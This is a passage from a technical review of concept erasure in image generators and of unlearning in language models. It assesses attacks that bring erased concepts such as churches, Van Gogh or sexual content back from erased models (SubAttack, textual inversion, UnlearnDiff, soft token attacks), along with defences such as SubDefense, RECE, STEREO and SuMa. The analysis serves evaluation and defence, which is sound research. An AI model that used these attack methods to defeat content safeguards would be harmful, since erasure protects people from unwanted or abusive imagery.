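| Instruction written without the soft prompt | 12.2 |
| Instruction written with the soft prompt | 12.5 |
| The soft prompt itself | 14.7 |

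The second row shows that 1.4 points of the 1.7-point improvement come from having the model look at the images and write a careful description. The other 0.3 points came with the soft prompt, which helped on ten datasets and hurt on the other ten. Retraining a soft prompt with a different random start typically changed its score by 20 to 28%, so an average difference this small could easily be chance. The gain was larger for aerial images (4.1 points) and documents (2.6), where the soft prompt may have added something, but these groups contain few datasets.

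The vectors also contained information that was missing from the text. When the researchers moved both to a newer Qwen model, the soft prompt beat the better of its two written versions on 18 of 20 datasets.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with methods that describe a model's internal vectors. In its test, one model processed a text that mentioned, say, a country, and a second model had to name the country's currency from the first model's activations. With Llama 3, a method trained for this purpose was right 64% of the time, and the untrained patching method from which InSPEcT derives was right 38% of the time. A model given only the text and the question, without any activations, was also right 64% of the time. With Ministral, the text-only model did better than both methods.

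Further experiments gave the describing model knowledge that the other model lacked. The describing model often answered from this knowledge as if it had found the answer in the other model's activations. A model asked to describe a learned embedding can do the same. It knows which instructions are common and may have seen pictures or examples of the task, so it can write a good description using little information from the embedding.

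A fluent description therefore needs a baseline made without the embedding. The fairest one keeps the questions, images and selection procedure the same and repeats the process with no embedding, with a random vector of the same length, and with an embedding for another task. If these runs all produce descriptions similar to the original, the text came from the procedure. Kongsomjit and colleagues' generic prompt is a weaker baseline because a translator could beat it just by writing in the style of a good instruction.

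### Choosing between sentences and weighted words

Sentences work well for embeddings that act as instructions to a language model, especially when the instruction concerns form, such as length, tone or which digits to use. Unlike a sum of words, they can also express how ideas relate. A real-token prompt is better when someone needs a string to type into another model and doesn't mind if it's unreadable, or when the behaviour is obvious enough for the search to find the right words.

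The text encoder in the erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't generate text, so it can't be used to verbalise an embedding. A separate model could caption the generated pictures, but the captions would describe the pictures, not the vector. A translator like Kongsomjit and colleagues' might work if trained on embeddings for many known concepts, though an adversarial embedding for an erased model could be quite unlike them. None of the experiments above tried this. A weighted sum is more practical here because one can put it straight back into the encoder, remove a word and see whether the church disappears.

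## What a recovered concept shows about what the model still encodes

If an erased model draws a church from a learned embedding, that shows it can draw one, but doesn't prove that it still encodes churches, meaning that its weights have kept what they learned about churches in training. The search for the embedding used pictures of churches, so some of what appears in the new picture may come from the search instead of the weights.

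### Three explanations for one picture

The concept may still be intact in the model and have lost only the connection to its usual word. In this case, which this report calls disconnection, the U-Net can still draw churches as well as before, but the text embedding of "church" no longer makes it do so, and the search has found another input that does.

Another explanation is reassembly: the model no longer encodes churches in particular but can still generate towers, pointed windows, stone walls and rows of benches, which the embedding combines into a church.

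Finally, the optimisation may itself have supplied the information by writing visual details from the pictures into the vector, as textual inversion must do for an object the model has never seen, such as a user's own mug.

A developer would respond differently to each explanation. If the concept was only disconnected, the erasure failed. If it was reassembled from parts, the erasure may be as good as one can hope for, since a useful image generator has to be able to draw towers and windows. If the optimisation supplied the concept, the test is flawed and would also "recover" churches from a model never trained on images of them. The explanations can overlap, because a vector only works through abilities the model already has.

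### Embeddings that also work in the original model

Chen and colleagues took the embeddings that SubAttack had learned against each erased model and put them into the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The original drew the concept from most prompts (in per cent):

| Concept | Learned on ESD | Learned on FMN | Learned on UCE | Learned on SPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 87.22 | 92.56 | 85.56 | 84.33 |
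| Van Gogh | 86.00 | 84.00 | 88.44 | 93.11 |

The researchers interpret this as evidence that the erased models inherited these associations from the original model and didn't form them independently. That may be true, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The original model can already generate churches, so it would probably generate one from any good description, wherever the description came from. The training pictures also came from the original model, and the shared text encoder gives every U-Net the same text embedding. Given how the researchers chose the test pairs, the word "church" would score 100% on this test.

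*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* had already reported such transfer for Van Gogh, using ordinary textual inversion and paintings from Google Images. Transfer therefore doesn't require training pictures generated by the original model, or an embedding made of words. The paper presents the transfer as further evidence that erasure merely remaps the concept, but the shared text encoder could explain this result too.

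Transfer is evidence that the embedding doesn't exploit a quirk of a single erased U-Net. An embedding that did would probably fail in other models, as most embeddings did when Trabucco and colleagues moved them between models with different text encoders.

Embeddings transfer unevenly between erased models. SubAttack's church embeddings learned on UCE worked on 86% of pairs in the original model but only 42% in ESD. For Van Gogh, the figures were 88% and 49%. Church embeddings learned on ESD worked on 84% of pairs in UCE. ESD has apparently blocked some inputs that UCE still responds to, because if every erased model had inherited the same associations, an embedding that worked in both UCE and the original should also have worked in ESD.

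*M-ErasureBench* (2025) supports the same conclusion for ten everyday categories, such as birds and trucks. Embeddings learned with access to the erased model's weights brought many categories back in more than half of the pictures, whichever erasure method had removed them. Embeddings learned without that access brought most categories back in less than half. The search often has to fit the embedding to the particular erased model, because an embedding that describes the concept well is not enough on its own.

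### Why UCE cannot have removed the concept

For UCE, one can answer the question without an attack. The method chooses each new cross-attention matrix by minimising the sum of squares given in the opening section. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W = W^{\text{old}}M, \qquad M=\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E} c_*c_i^\top+\sum_{c_j\in P} c_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E} c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{c_j\in P} c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

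If the inverse doesn't exist, one can add a small multiple of the identity matrix to both brackets without affecting the argument. $M$ depends only on text embeddings, so it is the same for the key and value matrices in every layer. Text enters the U-Net only through these matrices. The edited model therefore treats the text embedding $c$ exactly as the original treats $Mc$.

UCE leaves the original U-Net intact and puts a filter, $M$, in front of it. The U-Net still encodes everything it learned about churches, so this is a clear case of disconnection. If $E$ contains a single vector, $M$ differs from the identity by a rank-one matrix, so the filter can block at most one of the 768 directions.

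An embedding could get past UCE by being distorted in just the way that $M$ corrects. The original model has no filter, so such an embedding would probably produce something other than a church there. In the transfer test, 86% of the pairs produced churches in the original model too, so the embedding probably describes a church by itself.

The other methods fine-tune the network or add trained modules, so no such formula applies to them. Experiments are needed to find out whether the concept survived in those models.

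### Recovery without pictures of the concept

The best evidence for survival comes from experiments that never show the model the erased concept. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on other concepts of the same kind. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained on pictures of different celebrities. In another test they erased cars, ships and birds together. They then prompted the model with the ordinary names and measured how often the erased concept appeared (in per cent):

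| Erasure method | Celebrities, before → after | Objects, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 |

Pictures of other people probably could not have taught the model what the erased celebrities look like. After erasure with ESD and EraseDiff, that information must still have been in the weights, along with most of its connection to the celebrities' names. Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that an erased object could appear unprompted, such as a car in a picture of an aeroplane.

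UCE's low figures are consistent with the argument from its formula. UCE preserves other celebrities well, so fine-tuning on them probably does little to change how the model handles the erased names. A concept can remain in the weights even when this kind of fine-tuning doesn't recover it.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways erasure can work. Guidance-based avoidance steers the model away from the concept and may leave its knowledge of the concept intact. Destruction-based removal makes pictures of the concept unlikely whatever the input. To tell the two apart, they ran several tests on ten objects and three painting styles. One test keeps the ordinary prompt and adds extra random noise after each denoising step, so that the picture can drift away from the path set by erasure. They repeat this several times and keep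 the picture with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept.

The table compares this with textual inversion. The last column measures how well the models still draw other things, and all figures are the percentage of pictures that a classifier recognised:

| Erasure method | Plain name | Textual inversion | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
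| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

RECE repeatedly finds embeddings that regenerate the concept and removes them, while STEREO combines a search for adversarial prompts with fine-tuning. Task Vector trains a model to produce more of the concept and then shifts the weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent directly makes images of the concept less likely.

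The noise test supplies almost no information about the concept beyond its name. For example, choosing the best of seven pictures, one for each noise level that Lu and colleagues tried, adds less than three bits. The results of 22 to 31% for UCE and the two versions of ESD are therefore good evidence that something survived. However, the extra noise explains only part of these results. Standard samplers that add a normal amount of noise already gave 13 to 21% on these three models, and on UCE the extra noise added only about 4 points.

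Textual inversion hardly ever succeeded after gradient ascent, so the optimiser can't supply every concept to every model. But the gradient-ascent model also draws unrelated things much less recognisably than the UCE model does. It may be too damaged to use the information in the vector, and an undamaged model that lacks the concept might still draw it from such a vector.

A failed search doesn't prove that the concept is gone. In models erased with Task Vector, adding extra noise recovered the concept more often than textual inversion did, and Lu and colleagues show examples with churches where only the noise worked. A model erased with STEREO produced the concept in 21% of cases when it took over a picture after the original model had completed 10 of 50 steps. That result is harder to interpret, because the unfinished picture already contains some information about the concept.

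### How much the optimiser can supply

Schwinn and colleagues reported in 2024 that learned embeddings can recover supposedly deleted information from language models. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested what such a recovery proves by running the same attack on models that had never been trained on the information. They used TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about invented authors, whose details a model can know only from being trained on them.

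For each question, they appended learned embeddings and optimised them until the model produced the right answer. They started with one embedding and doubled the number whenever the search failed, up to 16. On average, the attack needed this many:

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the answers | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the answers | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained on them, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

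The number of embeddings needed varied a lot between questions, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. But the averages are so close that a large difference is unlikely. With more optimisation steps, one or two embeddings were enough for every answer. The attack therefore can't distinguish a model that has kept the answer from one that never had it.

Chen, Xu and colleagues also made the models produce strings of random characters, which the models could hardly have seen in training. One embedding was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten were enough for 400. Since each character came from a set of 94, the 150-character string contains $150\times\log_2 94$, or about 980, bits of information, nearly all of which must have come from the optimisation.

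The church case differs from the soft prompt case because SubAttack's embeddings have to work on hundreds of prompts and seeds that weren't used in the search, while the soft prompt only has to produce one fixed text that the person running the search already has. The resulting churches also differ from one another. Storing one training picture wouldn't achieve this.

Llama's embeddings have 4,096 numbers each, so the random strings used about a quarter of a bit per number. At the same rate, the 768 numbers in a Stable Diffusion embedding would hold about 184 bits, enough to pick fifteen words from a list of 5,000 but far too little for a detailed picture. This estimate is rough, because the rate for image generators may be quite different and the experiments with strings didn't establish an upper limit. Still, it suggests that an embedding could supply a good description of a church, and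 the model would then have to produce the image by reassembling things it can already draw.

Starting noise can hold much more information. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 it has 16,384 numbers, as many as the latent of the finished picture. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) ran the generation process backwards to find noise from which an erased model would reproduce a given picture. This worked well for nine erasure methods and six concepts, and they conclude that the information persists in the model. But they count any ability to generate a picture as memory, even if it comes from generalisation.

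They did check whether the noise was plausible as a random starting point. They compared its likelihood with that of noise recovered from ordinary photographs, and the two were usually similar. However, for $n$ random numbers from a standard bell curve,

$$-\log p(z_T)=\tfrac n2\log 2\pi+\tfrac12\lVert z_T\rVert^2 ,$$

so the likelihood depends only on the length of the noise vector. Noise that contains faint traces of a church can have exactly the same length as noise that doesn't.

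Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, show that this concern is justified. With an unrestricted search for the starting noise, even a network with random weights could reconstruct the target concept, although it had learned nothing at all. The latents on the way to such reconstructions had far too little energy, meaning squared length. In normal diffusion, the expected value at step $t$ is

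$$\mathbb E\lVert z_t\rVert^2=a_t\lVert z\rVert^2+(1-a_t)\,n .$$

Xiang and colleagues therefore penalise paths that fall far below this value. The penalty suppresses the false reconstructions in the random network, but the search still recovers erased concepts across twelve erasure methods. This makes the search a much better test, but a random network can't generate images of anything, so the control doesn't show what the search would find in a network that had learned to generate everything except churches.

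### Models that never learned the concept

A model trained without the concept is the most useful comparison, because it shows how often a search succeeds when there is nothing to recover. Let $K$ mean that the erased model has kept the concept and $R$ that the search succeeds. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(K\mid R)}{P(\text{not }K\mid R)}=\frac{P(R\mid K)}{P(R\mid \text{not }K)}\cdot\frac{P(K)}{P(\text{not }K)} .$$

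Suppose the search succeeds 90% of the time on models that have kept the concept. If it also succeeds 80% of the time on models that never had it, a success multiplies the odds that the concept survived erasure by only about 1.1. If it succeeds on those models 9% of the time, a success multiplies the odds by 10. Running more attacks on erased models can't establish the success rate on models that never had the concept.

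Under the strict definition of unlearning, an unlearned model should behave like one retrained without the data. If textual inversion can make the retrained model draw a church, an unlearned model that does the same can still meet this definition.

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* includes two early comparisons of how well textual inversion works for concepts that are common in a model's training data and concepts that are rare or missing. In one, the researchers trained small diffusion models on handwritten digits, once with all ten digits and once without zero. In the other, they applied textual inversion to four film characters in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Sonic and Miles Morales appear many times in LAION-5B, the image collection used to train the model, but the researchers found few or no pictures of Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. In both experiments,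 textual inversion worked significantly worse for the rare or missing concepts.

This is evidence that the optimiser can't easily supply everything. But the paper shows example pictures instead of success rates, and "worse" results could still include partial successes. A model that encodes Spider-Man also has many of the parts needed for Spider-Man 2099, so the film characters test whether the optimiser can recombine existing parts as much as whether it can supply missing ones.

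The closest comparison for Van Gogh is in *Opt-In Art*, by Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024). They trained an image generator with the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 9 million photographs, after filtering out paintings and most other art. They checked 10,000 of the remaining images and found about 70 with some kind of art, such as sculptures and logos, but no paintings. When they applied textual inversion with Van Gogh's paintings, this model couldn't produce his style, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 could.

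So a single embedding apparently couldn't supply Van Gogh's style to a model trained without paintings, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the model used BERT as its text encoder because CLIP was trained on images and might have brought in some knowledge of art. Textual inversion may work less well with BERT, which one could check by trying it on a photographed object. Second, the model was trained without any painters, while a Stable Diffusion model with Van Gogh erased still encodes Monet and Munch. Separating disconnection from reassembly would require a model trained on every painter except Van Gogh.

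Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned the model's weights on 9 to 50 paintings by each artist, which did teach it the styles. Fine-tuning on pictures of an erased concept is therefore a poor test of whether the model still encodes it, because the pictures can teach the concept again. Suriyakumar and colleagues avoid this problem by training on pictures of other things.

For churches, the experiment would train a U-Net on data without churches, keep the CLIP text encoder, and run the same search with the same pictures on this model and the erased models. The experimenters would have to decide whether abbeys, cathedrals and distant steeples count as churches. Deleting captions that contain the word would not be enough, because the pictures would remain. Training such a model would be expensive but feasible. The photograph-only generator took 11,432 GPU-hours, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion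 1.4.

### What the restriction to words adds

SubAttack restricts its embeddings to weighted sums of words, such as "abbey" and "mary". This may not limit how much visual detail the optimiser can supply, because such sums may reach most of the embedding space, as discussed earlier.

The words in a decomposition bring their own information. "Abbey" keeps its meaning in the text encoder, and a U-Net that was never trained on churches might still be able to generate abbeys. SubAttack's result for garbage trucks includes "dumpster" and "landfill", which fit the idea that the model rebuilds the concept from related ones at least as well as the idea that the original concept survived. A list of related words shows that the concept can be described to the model in other terms, but this would also be true of many models that had never learned it.

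Chen and colleagues propose measuring how much of a concept remains by the CLIP similarity between the learned embeddings and the concept's name. For Van Gogh it is 0.61 on ESD and 0.74 on UCE, and for churches it ranges from 0.76 on ESD to 0.85 on FMN. The scores tend to be higher where prompting with the plain name still produces the concept, so they may add little to that simpler test. They also measure the vector that the search found, using the shared text encoder, so they reflect what remains in the U-Net only indirectly.

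Testing SubAttack on a model never trained on churches could show whether its restriction to words strengthens the evidence. If ordinary textual inversion made that model draw churches and SubAttack didn't, the restriction would have kept the optimiser from supplying the concept, and SubAttack's success on an erased model would be much stronger evidence that the concept survived erasure. If both attacks worked, the words would make the embedding easier to read without making it better evidence.

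### The strongest conclusion from each finding

| Finding | Strongest conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| A learned embedding makes an erased model draw the concept | The model can draw it from some input, so the erasure doesn't stop someone who has the weights. Where the information came from remains open. |
| SubAttack's embeddings work in the original model on 84 to 93% of pairs | The embeddings describe the concept in a way that isn't specific to one erased model. Inheritance is possible but not established. |
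| Embeddings learned on UCE work about half as often on ESD as in the original | The two erasures block different inputs. |
| UCE's formula amounts to a filter in front of the original U-Net | UCE leaves the visual knowledge in place. |
| Fine-tuning on other concepts brings erased ones back after ESD and EraseDiff | Much of the concept survived in these models' weights. |
| Textual inversion almost never works after gradient ascent | The optimiser can't supply a concept to every model. The concept may be gone, or the model may be too damaged to draw it. |
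| Language models that never learned an answer give it as easily as those that did | Optimising soft prompts for a known answer can't show that a language model has kept it. |
| A random network reconstructs pictures from optimised starting noise | Reconstruction by an unrestricted search for noise is not evidence of stored knowledge. |
| Textual inversion fails to produce Van Gogh's style in a model trained on photographs | One embedding probably can't supply the style to a model without paintings. A model that knows other painters might still reassemble it. |
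| The words in a SubAttack embedding relate to the erased concept | One can describe the concept to the model through related words. This doesn't show that the model kept the concept itself. |

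## Removing the recovered directions from the model

If the directions that SubAttack finds are the reason churches reappear, removing them should stop the model from generating churches. Chen and colleagues tested this with SubDefense, which removes the directions from the embedding table. Removing the wrong directions should have little effect, so SubDefense tests the interpretation and may also protect the model.

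### Subtracting a direction from every word

SubDefense puts $K$ recovered embeddings into the columns of a matrix $V$ and replaces each token embedding $e_i$ with

$$e_i' = e_i - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top e_i .$$

The subtracted part is the projection of $e_i$ onto the subspace that the recovered embeddings span, so what remains is perpendicular to all of them. The U-Net and the rest of the text encoder stay the same.

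The earlier example with "stone", "tower" and "church" shows the effect. Let the only recovered embedding be $v=(2,1)$, so that the formula becomes $e' = e - \frac{v\cdot e}{5}\,v$:

| Token | Before | Part removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| stone | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.2, −0.4) |
| tower | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.2) | (−0.4, 0.8) |
| church | (1, 1) | (1.2, 0.6) | (−0.2, 0.4) |

Before the repair, $v$ equalled two parts stone plus one part tower, and also stone plus church. Both sums are now (0, 0). Any other decomposition of $v$ would also sum to zero, because the projection depends only on $v$ and not on the words that describe it. A successful repair can therefore confirm that a direction matters, but not that the word list is right. One could project out the unreadable vectors from textual inversion in the same way. To test the words, one could compare removing the subspace spanned by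 the top 50 words with removing 50 learned directions, but Chen and colleagues don't report such a test.

The example exaggerates the damage to other words because it removes one of only two dimensions. In a space of 768 dimensions, removing 20 directions reduces the squared length of a randomly oriented vector by 2.6% on average, and removing 100 reduces it by 13%.

Changing the table doesn't affect embeddings found by textual inversion, because they don't come from the table. Chen and colleagues therefore also apply the projection to any embedding a user supplies. This could work on a website that accepts uploaded embeddings, but someone who has the model's files can skip the projection or load the original table, which comes with the public CLIP encoder.

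### New attacks on a repaired model

Chen and colleagues tested the repair with new attack embeddings learned after it was applied. The projection turns each of the old embeddings into zero, so reusing them would not have tested the repair. On UCE, they removed 20 directions and compared SubDefense with RECE, another repair.

RECE comes from Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. It starts from a model edited with UCE and looks for a text embedding $c'$ that makes the new cross-attention matrices respond as the old ones did to the erased concept $c$:

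$$\min_{c'} \sum_i \lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c' - W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert c'\rVert_2^2 .$$

RECE then erases $c'$ the same way UCE erased $c$, and can repeat the cycle. The second term limits the length of $c'$ because erasing a long $c'$ harms unrelated concepts. Each step has an exact solution, so the whole process takes about three seconds.

UCE sets $W^{\text{new}}=W^{\text{old}}M$, where $M$ is the filter from the previous section. If $M$ is invertible and $\lambda$ is zero, one solution is $c'=M^{-1}c$, the embedding that the filter turns back into $c$. RECE blocks a way of undoing the filter, but doesn't search for other descriptions of a church.

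The table gives the success rates in per cent. UnlearnDiff is an attack that adds a string of real tokens to each prompt:

| Model | Church, SubAttack | Church, UnlearnDiff | Van Gogh, SubAttack | Van Gogh, UnlearnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 82.67 | 61.67 | 98.33 | 100 |
| UCE with RECE | 80.33 | 50.78 | 84.44 | 61.67 |
| UCE with SubDefense | 5.22 | 39.78 | 29.44 | 52.78 |

These rates are safer to use than the differences printed beside them. For instance, the paper reports the fall from 61.67% to 39.78% as 64.34 points, but the correct figure is 21.89.

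RECE hardly hinders SubAttack on churches. This is consistent with the formula, because most of the church embeddings SubAttack learns for UCE also work in the original model, which has no filter to undo.

The comparison favours SubDefense, however, because the 20 directions it removes came from SubAttack, the same attack used to test it. Gong and colleagues designed RECE with text attacks in mind. Against UnlearnDiff, SubDefense is ahead by only 9 to 11 points.

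The 5.22% also overstates how well the repair works, because UnlearnDiff's strings of ordinary tokens still produce a church in 39.78% of cases, even though every token has lost the 20 directions. UnlearnDiff has the advantage of optimising a separate string for each picture, while SubAttack uses the same five embeddings for all of them. A string also gives the text encoder several vectors to combine.

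### How the effect varies

With 100 directions removed, newly learned SubAttack embeddings had these success rates, again in per cent:

| Model | Church, before → after | Van Gogh, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91.33 → 40.22 | 81.00 → 17.00 |
| FMN | 82.67 → 13.78 | 96.33 → 22.78 |
| UCE | 82.67 → 3.22 | 93.78 → 14.33 |
| SPM | 84.89 → 23.78 | 82.78 → 12.33 |

Two of the starting rates differ from those in the paper's main results, which are 97.78% for churches on FMN and 98.33% for Van Gogh on UCE, but the drops are large with either set of rates.

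For churches on UCE, removing the first 20 directions achieved most of the reduction in how often churches came back, and removing the next 80 lowered the rate by only 2 more points. On ESD, churches still came back in 40% of cases after the repair, compared with the 9% that the plain name produced before it. This is surprising, because ESD had blocked more of the transferred embeddings than UCE. A new search on ESD can evidently still find inputs that the 100 directions don't cover.

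Chen and colleagues also applied SubDefense to the original Stable Diffusion, from which no concept had been erased. SubAttack's success rate on churches fell from 100% to 78.33% with 20 directions removed, 46.67% with 100 and 10% with 200. Because the original U-Net encodes churches, a low success rate after SubDefense means only that this attack can no longer reach the concept through the altered vocabulary. The concept may still be in the model.

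The same experiment suggests that UCE and SubDefense reinforce each other. SubAttack succeeds about 80% of the time against UCE alone or against SubDefense alone with 20 directions removed, but only 5% of the time against the two combined. However, the rates for the original model are all multiples of 1/60, so they probably come from a small test.

Chen and colleagues don't report an important control, the effect of removing directions unrelated to the concept. Removing 100 random directions, or 100 learned for parachutes, would show how much of the fall is due to general damage to the vocabulary. Removing random sums of the 5,000 tokens selected for "church" would be a stricter comparison, because these sums are related to churches but were not optimised to produce them.

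### What the removal costs

To measure the cost, Chen and colleagues generated pictures from 10,000 ordinary captions and used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its caption. They varied the number of directions only for sexual content on ESD. The table combines these scores with the success rate of unrestricted textual inversion on the same model. A dash means that they report no figure:

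| Directions removed | Match with captions (higher is better) | Textual inversion success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.13 | 85.11 |
| 20 | 30.02 | – |
| 50 | 29.86 | – |
| 100 | 29.58 | 75.67 |
| 200 | 28.54 | – |
| 230 | – | 65.78 |
| 270 | – | 37.44 |
| 300 | 26.15 | – |
| 320 | – | 28.11 |
| 350 | 24.72 | 18.11 |
| 390 | – | 8.89 |

Removing the first 100 directions lowers the caption score by 0.55, removing the second 100 lowers it by another 1.04, and removing the third 100 by another 2.39. Image quality, measured by FID, also changes little at first, going from 18.23 to 19.20 after 100 directions are removed. Learning the directions is also slow. Each takes about eight minutes, so learning 100 takes more than 13 hours on one GPU, and learning 390 takes over two days.

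An average over ordinary captions can hide damage to concepts close to the erased one. Chen and colleagues therefore removed Van Gogh directions from ESD and checked prompts for other painters, with 60 pictures per group. The table gives the change in the match between prompt and picture:

| Prompts | 20 directions removed | 50 directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | −0.801 | −1.193 |
| Picasso | −0.435 | −0.541 |
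| Monet | −0.492 | −0.385 |
| Paintings in general | −0.023 | −0.120 |
| Cézanne | +0.415 | +0.154 |
| Rembrandt | −0.307 | +0.257 |

With 20 directions removed, Monet's score falls more than half as much as Van Gogh's. The difference is clearer with 50 removed, but Picasso's score still falls almost half as much as Van Gogh's. Rembrandt's score falls and then rises above its starting point, so some of these changes may be due to chance, and the paper gives no margins of error. ESD had already suppressed Van Gogh, so his score had less room to fall.

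Removing the directions seems to do less damage to words that merely appear in a decomposition. "Blue" and "star" are prominent in the Van Gogh embeddings for UCE, yet after the repair the model still drew a star-shaped lantern and a lake reflecting a blue sky. Only six such prompts are shown, but the result is plausible because a word loses only the part of its embedding that lies in the removed subspace. If the embedding of "star" had a cosine of 0.3 with its projection onto that subspace, for example, it would keep 91% of its squared length.

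### Embeddings that don't depend on the words

The textual inversion results are the strongest evidence that the recovered subspace does not contain everything that remains of the erased concept. Removing 100 directions lowered SubAttack's success on this model from 97.56% to 42.33% and UnlearnDiff's from 51.11% to 4.56%. Textual inversion, which can use any vector, still succeeded 75.67% of the time.

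Removing 390 of the 768 directions brought that rate down to 8.89%, but it also removed about half the squared length of a typical vector. Images already matched their captions poorly when 350 directions were removed, so the model may fail to draw the concept because it no longer follows ordinary prompts.

The success rates may even be too low. Chen and colleagues ran textual inversion again after the repair and projected the embedding it found, but they don't say whether the search accounted for that projection. An attacker who knew about the projection could search only among vectors that it leaves unchanged.

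Textual inversion may still work after the removal because SubAttack missed some directions. Two runs on the same model overlap by only about 0.31, so removing the directions from one run leaves much of the other run's subspace untouched. Pooling directions from many runs would show whether a more complete search helps. If textual inversion still worked after removing several hundred pooled directions, missed directions would be a less convincing explanation.

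CLIP's vocabulary may also not capture everything a model retains, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. SubAttack builds its embeddings from tokens, while textual inversion can use visual details that no token describes. One could test this explanation by projecting out embeddings learned by textual inversion. If far fewer than 390 were enough, the restriction to words would largely explain why SubAttack needs so many.

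Alternatively, there may be no small subspace that the concept depends on. SubDefense assumes that an embedding needs a component along certain directions to produce the concept. But the text encoder is nonlinear, and embeddings that produce a concept can lie close to unrelated words, as with the one near "strawberry" that produced a sombrero. If such embeddings are scattered throughout the space, removing a subspace leaves many of them available, and the search weakens only as the space shrinks. In that case, removing 390 random directions might work nearly as well as removing 390 learned ones.

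Chen and colleagues give nonlinear structure, missed directions, the optimisation of the attacks and classifier errors as possible reasons for the remaining success. Classifier errors can hardly explain a rate of 75.67%, since the rate was 0% when the same repaired model was given plain prompts.

### Retraining against learned embeddings

Other repairs change how the model responds to adversarial embeddings instead of making them unavailable. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) alternates between erasing a concept and finding a new embedding that restores it. It then returns to the original model and fine-tunes it once, steering it away from all the embeddings it found and towards a harmless anchor concept.

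*SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and Pham, 2025) also collects embeddings over several rounds, but is designed to do less damage. It saves two vectors from each textual inversion run, the final one and the one from step 50 of 500. The early vector usually represents something more general, such as a cat instead of the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat. Fine-tuning then moves the keys and values of the final vectors into the subspace spanned by those of the early ones. An additional loss trains the model to treat the concept's name like a more general term.

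Nguyen and colleagues tested several repairs with newly learned embeddings on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The FID scores are for pictures from ordinary captions, and lower is better:

| Model | Van Gogh, textual inversion (%) | Van Gogh, UnlearnDiff (%) | Van Gogh, FID | Garbage truck, textual inversion (%) | Garbage truck, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 82 | 17.04 | 74 | 17.04 |
| AdvUnlearn | 83 | 3 | 17.73 | 68 | 18.08 |
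| STEREO | 0 | 0 | 28.04 | 2 | 27.22 |
| SuMa | 5 | 7 | 17.18 | 3 | 17.94 |

STEREO blocks nearly all the attacks but clearly lowers the quality of other pictures. SuMa is almost as robust in this comparison, which its own developers ran, and keeps the quality close to the original. It was designed for narrow concepts, such as a dog breed or a particular celebrity, so the results may not carry over to churches. SubDefense has no published textual inversion results for Van Gogh or garbage trucks, so it can't be added to the table.

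In another experiment, retraining with STEREO's second stage against two learned embeddings left an average attack success rate of 85.32%, while retraining against three left 3.21%. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesise that a concept occupies a subspace, and that erasing the subspace also disables embeddings whose cosine with it exceeds 0.6. If so, retraining affects inputs well beyond the vectors used for it. SubDefense's projection removes only the chosen directions, and textual inversion still found working embeddings among those it lets through, all of which have a cosine of exactly zero with the removed directions. This difference could explain why three vectors are enough for STEREO's retraining while SubDefense needs hundreds, though the concepts and tests also differ.

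Mapping the subspace alone isn't enough either. In the supplement to *SuMa*, leaving out the additional loss raised textual inversion's success from 5% to 76% for Van Gogh and from 3% to 29% for garbage trucks.

*Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) describes DES, which retrains the text encoder in about 90 seconds. DES moves the encoder's outputs for unwanted prompts towards those for harmless ones, while keeping the harmless outputs in place. For Van Gogh, the paper reports an attack success rate of 2% against UnlearnDiff and an FID of 16.67, compared with 16.70 for the original model. DES may still not stop textual inversion. AdvUnlearn, which also retrains the text encoder, had the same 2% rate against UnlearnDiff but failed to stop textual inversion in Nguyen and colleagues' test.

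Ahn and Jung tested textual inversion for sexual content, and the attack succeeded 5.76% of the time after DES. The rate after SubDefense was 75.67%, but the two tests differ too much to rank the methods. Ahn and Jung's attack succeeded only 35.13% of the time on the original model and 18.12% on ESD, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 85.11% on ESD before any repair.

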